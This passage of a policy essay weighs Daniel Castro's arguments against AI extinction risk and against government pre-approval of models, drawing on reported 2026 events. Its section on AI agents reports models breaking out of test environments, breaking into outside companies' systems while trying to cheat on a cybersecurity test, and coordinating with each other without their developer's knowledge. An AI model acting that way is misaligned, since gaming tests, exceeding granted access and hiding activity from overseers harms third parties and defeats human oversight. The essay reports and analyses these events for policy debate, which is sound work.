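Bourgon is more certain than his evidence allows, though. A chess program that beats every human gains no power outside the game. He treats persuading people and planning how to gain power as further tasks for developers to automate, which is plausible but still an extrapolation. He also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

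An essay in the magazine Noema makes a similar argument about "checkpoints" on any path to extinction, but treats them as warning signs that the danger is becoming real. Castro's chain is more useful for this than for multiplying guesses, since some of his conditions can be compared with what AI systems have already done.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Castro writes that researchers have seen AI agents behave unexpectedly "in controlled environments". That description was already out of date when he published it.

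On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment. According to Fortune (2026), they broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and had helped each other through an internal message board without the company's knowledge. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. Meta confirmed a similar break-in on August 5. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, according to a report that Willison (2026) quotes.

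Human error explains part of this. Configuration mistakes gave the Anthropic and Meta models internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic explains that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, and had deliberately left off the cyber safeguards used in its released models. The OpenAI case is harder to excuse, because an agent found and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get out. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

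These incidents bear on three of Castro's conditions. OpenAI's agents were only pursuing a test score, but they harmed an unrelated company in the process. They also got into systems they had not been given access to. Detection was poor as well. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and it missed a fourth case.

The same investigation also gives Castro some support. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing beyond those four cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Amodei acknowledges that the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries about a more capable group of agents with the same faults, which he thinks might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if that forecast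 came true, the result would be far short of extinction. The incidents make the middle of Castro's chain more believable but provide much less evidence about its last step.

### Grey goo and the collider

Castro also points to earlier fears about technology. Engineers once imagined "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying nanomachines that would consume the world. Physicists suggested that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Neither disaster happened, and Castro thinks warnings about AI deserve the same skepticism.

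He supports this with *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, which his ITIF colleague Hodan Omaar submitted in December 2023 to the same forum as Bourgon. Omaar does use the collider to argue that halting physics research would have been a mistake, but she also writes that "the absence of catastrophe does not mean that policymakers should ignore potential risks". Because lawmakers couldn't know which experts were right about AI, she proposed an institute to develop tests for human-level general AI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response. She modeled it on the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial life.

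The collider is also a poor comparison because physicists could calculate whether it was safe, and they knew that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. The Economist recounts that before the first nuclear test in 1945, Hans Bethe calculated that the bomb almost certainly could not set the atmosphere on fire. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI system, whose workings Bourgon describes as trillions of numbers that no one can interpret. Grey goo is even weaker evidence, because nobody built the machines that would have tested the fear.

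Any list of failed extinction warnings also cannot show whether extinction was a remote danger or a serious one. Every warning on record would be a false alarm either way, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true.

### Whether more capable AI is safer

Castro argues that greater capability could make AI safer as well as more dangerous. A more capable system may be better at recognizing dangerous actions, following constraints and detecting attacks. It could also help researchers search for vulnerabilities, test safeguards and study the inner workings of other models. If companies keep AI weak, they also limit their tools for managing its risks.

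Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say something similar. According to Nolan, they claim that stronger models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although their failures can be more severe. Whether that counts as safer depends on the size of both effects. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected harm is five times greater. (These numbers are invented too.)

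OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks people will need powerful AI to make later AI safe, but he also favors voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that could require a slowdown. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into alignment and wants an extra year or two to study them before much stronger ones arrive. Researchers would still have their current models during a slowdown. Castro's argument works well against a pause in 2023, when there was little worth studying, but it is much less effective against one in 2026 unless he can show that safety research needs the next generation of models more than it needs time with this one.

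### What AI can and can't do

Castro also thinks the technology is less mature than some extinction scenarios assume. Self-driving cars still operate only under carefully defined conditions, household robots can do little, and AI struggles in open-ended real-world settings. He adds that this doesn't mean superintelligence is impossible or distant.

Other experts have similar doubts. According to Brookings, 76 percent of 475 AI researchers in a March 2025 report thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species.

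However, the current weaknesses of AI systems are a bad guide to how long those weaknesses will last. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI systems struggled to talk coherently in 2019, but that did not mean success was twenty years away. In 2025 they were struggling with the video game Pokémon.

Castro's own record illustrates the problem. In their 2023 report on tech panics, he and Grady described language models as merely parroting their training data. A system that only did that could not have produced two mathematical results from 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). In October OpenAI released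 an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

Castro's point about the physical world still has some merit, because an AI that can prove theorems can't necessarily operate a robot. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need bodies, and household robots are a poor measure of the danger Coxon warns about, which is systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

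### What changed after 2023

Castro now accepts much more about AI's risks than he did in 2023. In December 2025, ITIF (2025) still called AI systems "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" in its summary of an article he wrote for The Dispatch. In May 2026 he told a trade publication that "the cyber threat is real", according to ITIF (2026). By September he was listing fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and unexpected behavior by agents as risks that people can measure and study, and he supported alignment research and better containment of models.

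Castro still opposes slowing down AI development because he thinks the benefits are too valuable to delay. Amodei also finds this argument strong, since his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. They disagree about whether added safety is worth waiting somewhat longer for such cures.

Castro still argues that a ban would help China. In his statement against the Sanders and Casar bill, he said that China would not stop developing advanced AI if the United States did, so a ban would give Beijing an advantage without removing the danger. This is a good argument against an American ban with no matching commitment from China, but it doesn't show that winning the race would make anyone safe. If a system's objectives conflict with human interests and nobody can control it, Americans are in danger even if an American company built it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*,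 Abiri (2025) makes a related objection to the belief that countries can gain security by dismantling safety oversight to win the race.

Most of the people Castro is answering want other countries to slow down too. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Bourgon wants a coalition of countries that would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly consider it safe, and would keep advanced chips from countries that refuse to join. Such an agreement would achieve little unless its members could detect cheating. In 2023 Bourgon asked Congress to fund research into how to tell whether a cluster of computers was developing AI, and in 2026 Amodei still called verification a serious challenge. Castro's point about China will have force until that problem is solved.

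## The AI rules Castro supports and opposes

Castro opposes slowing AI down, but he accepts that governments will sometimes regulate it. He gave his fullest advice on how to do so in his February 2023 report on ten principles for regulators. Castro tells lawmakers to consider other options first, such as industry codes of practice, because companies can usually write and update rules faster than legislatures can. The Center for Data Innovation (2023) took the same approach that July, when it supported the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the Biden administration. If lawmakers still decide to regulate, Castro wants them to follow these principles:

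1. Avoid pro-human biases. If a task is legal for a person, it should be legal for an AI system.
2. Regulate performance, not process. Set the result a system must achieve and let firms choose how to achieve it.
3. Regulate sectors, not technologies. Write narrow rules for particular uses, such as driving or diagnosis.
4. Avoid AI myopia. Deal with all biased hiring, for example, and not only biased hiring by AI.
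5. Define AI precisely. The first version of the European Union's AI Act was so broad that it would probably have covered Microsoft Excel.
6. Enforce existing rules. Laws on discrimination, product liability and worker safety already apply to firms that use AI.
7. Ensure benefits outweigh costs. Count lost innovation as well as the cost of compliance.
8. Optimize regulations. Find the most efficient way to reach the goal.
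9. Treat firms equally. Don't exempt small or domestic companies.
10. Seek expertise. Involve technical and industry experts, and train or hire staff who understand AI.

Castro had given senators some of this advice years earlier, when he testified before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on December 12, 2017 (ITIF, 2017). He asked for rules by sector, a focus on outcomes over transparency, and enforcement against firms that cause "tangible harm" rather than those that "merely make missteps without injury", according to the transcript in New's *Congressional Testimony for "Digital Decision-Making"*. He also expected companies to fix many problems, including bias, without a regulator.

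### How the principles apply to safety

Castro illustrates the second principle with credit scoring. He would have regulators require lenders to show that their models assess risk accurately for every protected group, rather than require them to train the models on diverse data. This works well for loans because a lender eventually learns who repaid. But for a catastrophe that must never happen, a regulator can only measure what a model can do and how it behaves in tests.

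For the third principle, he compares AI to a knife, which a chef, a soldier and a surgeon use differently. Workplace regulators have separate rules for scalpels, kitchen knives and power-tool blades. He likewise wants transport regulators to handle self-driving cars and insurance regulators to handle credit scores. But a model good at finding software flaws could threaten a hospital, a bank and a power station in the same week, and no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

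The ninth principle opposes exempting small businesses from a rule on the grounds that it would cost them too much. Castro would rather lawmakers make the rule cheaper for every company to follow. He argues that if consumers need the protection, they need it whatever the size of the company.

### Mandatory testing before release

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent safety tests for AI models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Quartz (2026) reports that the rule would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk.

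This rule has a mixed result under Castro's principles. It meets the second if testers examine what a model does, not how the company trained it. It meets the tenth because independent experts would run the tests. Castro praises the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for its independent reviews of facial recognition.

The rule is also defined fairly precisely, because a computing threshold is a clear number, but choosing the right number is difficult. In her article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado warns that too broad a definition of frontier models would burden relatively benign ones. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

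The rule fails the third principle because it regulates a technology and not a sector. It also fails the ninth, and this is a real flaw, because a small company with an equally dangerous model would escape the tests. The sixth principle also counts against the rule, since hacking is already a crime, but hacking laws punish whoever misuses a model and don't keep a dangerous one off the market.

The seventh principle, on costs and benefits, matters most. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) argues that safety testing costs too little, compared with training, to slow innovation. Castro worries more about time and politics than about what the tests cost.

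### Why he opposes government approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had raised fears about cyberattacks. Castro calls those fears legitimate, but he rejects Hassett's solution in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026).

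Castro argues that a model is an information product, closer to software or speech than to a drug. American law punishes fraud and defamation after publication but doesn't make writers ask permission first. The comparison to speech is reasonable for a chatbot that writes essays, but much weaker for an agent that can break into a company's servers, because such an agent does more than publish.

Castro also says approval would take too long. Companies often develop models in months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. But few people propose anything that slow for AI, and Castro counts the delay from aircraft reviews without counting the crashes they prevent, although his own seventh principle requires counting both.

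His stronger objection is that an administration that controlled releases could use that power against companies it disliked. Castro points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which he thinks would have gone very differently if officials could have held up all the company's frontier models.

However, voluntary arrangements can also be political. Castro warns that the administration might use government contracts to impose conditions on AI companies. In June the White House issued an executive order with a voluntary evaluation process, which it said was not a licensing regime. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that shares Castro's dislike of pre-approval, writes that the order only "supposedly" made evaluation voluntary. A law with fixed deadlines and court appeals could leave officials less room for favoritism than private pressure does.

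Castro argues that American approval wouldn't stop foreign developers from releasing models whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. That is true, and it limits what any national rule can achieve. But a decision to release such a model can matter a great deal, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

Instead of approval, he wants Congress to give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. He also wants the government to use AI to strengthen computer security, since criminals were exploiting old and badly written software before these models existed.

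### The White House framework and state laws

Castro had been much happier with the White House two months earlier, when it sent Congress its legislative recommendations on AI. In his March statement, he praised the recommendations for proposing parental controls instead of sweeping age checks and for calling for better law enforcement tools against AI-enabled fraud. He also liked their emphasis on training workers and their position that courts should decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

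Other supporters of a national approach were less satisfied. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Marar (2026) welcomes a federal baseline but finds important gaps in the framework. People at an Axios conference complained that the copyright section was unclear, and Republicans disagreed about AI's effects on children, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

Castro saw preemption, in which federal law would override state AI laws, as the most important recommendation. He wants a "light-touch national framework" that would still let states enforce general laws. He argues that fifty sets of rules for one general-purpose technology would raise costs and slow its use.

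He has held this view through several failed attempts to override state AI laws. In May 2025, House Republicans tried to block these laws for ten years, and Castro said a patchwork of state rules would cause delays, according to ITIF's *Why Do GOP Lawmakers Want to Ban State-Level AI Regulation?* (2025). He repeated the warning when the Senate dropped the plan, according to ITIF's *Senate Kills Off Proposed Moratorium on State AI Law Enforcement* (2025). In June 2026, a draft federal bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). By late November, Congress was considering a federal "floor" instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

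The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). This argument doesn't apply to Castro's proposal, because he wants Congress to act.

The rules that would replace the state laws matter more. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed writing the main state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, into federal law before overriding the states. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the measures in its own framework. Castro's light-touch version could leave the country with one set of rules that is easier to follow but does less about catastrophic risks.

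### Two coalitions in Congress

Castro set out his wider agenda on November 16, 2026, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*. He describes two alliances that could shape the next round of laws.

The first would unite progressive Democrats and populist Republicans, as Bernie Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon have begun to do. Castro expects it to favor pauses in AI development, bans on new data centers, heavy taxes on AI companies, and "expansive regulations" on subjects from model safety to competition. He concedes that some of these proposals may address legitimate concerns, but thinks that together they would hold back American companies.

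He prefers a coalition of pragmatists from both parties that would make data centers pay their fair share of electricity costs and meet environmental standards. It would also spend more federal money on AI safety research and support the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is most likely CAISI under a new name.

Much of the rest of his agenda aims to get people to use AI. In *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, from September, Castro proposes a national strategy to pick ten sectors, set adoption targets and have Congress measure progress every year. He notes that the move to electronic health records took about $40 billion in federal spending and says AI will need similar leadership. He accepts a large role for government, but wants it to promote AI actively and restrict it only in narrow ways.

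The November article is partly a reply to "Tech Realism", a memo from the center-left think tank Third Way. The memo divides the debate into "Reckless Optimists", who oppose meaningful oversight, and "Reactionary Pessimists", who want to ban AI or pause it indefinitely. Third Way proposes a middle course that lets innovation continue with safety guardrails, consumer protection and help for workers. Castro calls these priorities important but complains that they leave out what government should do to spread AI's benefits.

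That is a fair addition, but his own division also has a gap because it groups broad safety rules with bans on data centers, although many people want the rules without the bans. Fortune (2026) describes bipartisan proposals for oversight of frontier AI, including the FRONTIER Act. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the coalition, Chamber of Progress, wants Congress to set these standards after Democrats take the majority in January.

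### The power to stop a model

Amodei doesn't fit either coalition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants much stronger laws than Castro does. He would require companies to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside their labs. He would also let the government block risky training and have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

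He argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully companies build it. Yet a company that takes extra care may fall behind one that doesn't. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already delayed training. A law would impose the same delay on its competitors. It would also take the final decision away from a company that stands to make billions of dollars from going ahead.

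*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Castro's point about time has some force. If a company normally takes six months to develop a model, a 90-day wait lengthens the process by about half. Whether that is too much depends on how likely the wait is to prevent serious harm.

Others deny that regulation slows innovation at all. Ron De Jesus, an executive at a privacy software company, argues in Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025) that rules make people trust a technology and use it more. He says privacy laws pushed companies to improve encryption. Castro complained in 2023 that a European official had made the same argument about trust with "virtually no evidence". De Jesus shows that companies can innovate under regulation, but not that they innovate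 more because of it. His employer also benefits when companies need help with privacy rules.

Despite this dispute, Castro and Amodei both want safety research, better security and tests by outsiders. ITIF also lists an October article in which Castro argues that antitrust law should let AI companies work together on safety standards. The two disagree mainly about whether the government should be able to stop a model before it has hurt anyone. Amodei thinks it should, because the first serious harm might be too large to learn from. Castro opposes giving the government that power, a position that follows from the innovation principle.

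### Would voluntary testing be enough?

The answer is different for each of the risks that Castro accepts.

His approach is reasonable for fraud and disinformation. Most of the harm depends on what users do after release, so testing beforehand would miss much of it. Investigators can find the culprits, and courts can order them to pay.

Cyberattacks are a harder problem. Testers can discover that a model is dangerously good at breaking into systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. But Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that CAISI had a budget of only $15 million and that the Institute for Progress says it needs $84 million a year. Castro supports more funding, which would help. One federal bill would authorize $100 million a year, according to LawAI.

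Money wouldn't help if a company refused the tests or released a model despite a bad result. Castro says the major developers have generally not objected to government access. If so, a legal duty to test would burden them little and would mainly affect a company that did object. Google's compromise has the same gap. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, proposes a federally overseen body to set standards, but the audits would be voluntary.

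Voluntary tests before release are least effective against unexpected behavior by agents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing, so a check just before release would have come too late. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a reporter that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. Encode quoted her view that extra barriers to release would do nothing about those risks and would delay independent experts' access to advanced models.

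Toner's point supports Castro's case against pre-approval, but it also reveals a gap in his alternative. Evaluators inside the labs could see models that the public can't, and Amodei would require every frontier company to give evaluators that access. Castro has called for incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems, according to ITIF. Both depend on companies revealing their failures, including embarrassing ones. Congress could require companies to report serious incidents within days, including those involving unreleased models, without giving any official the power to block a release.
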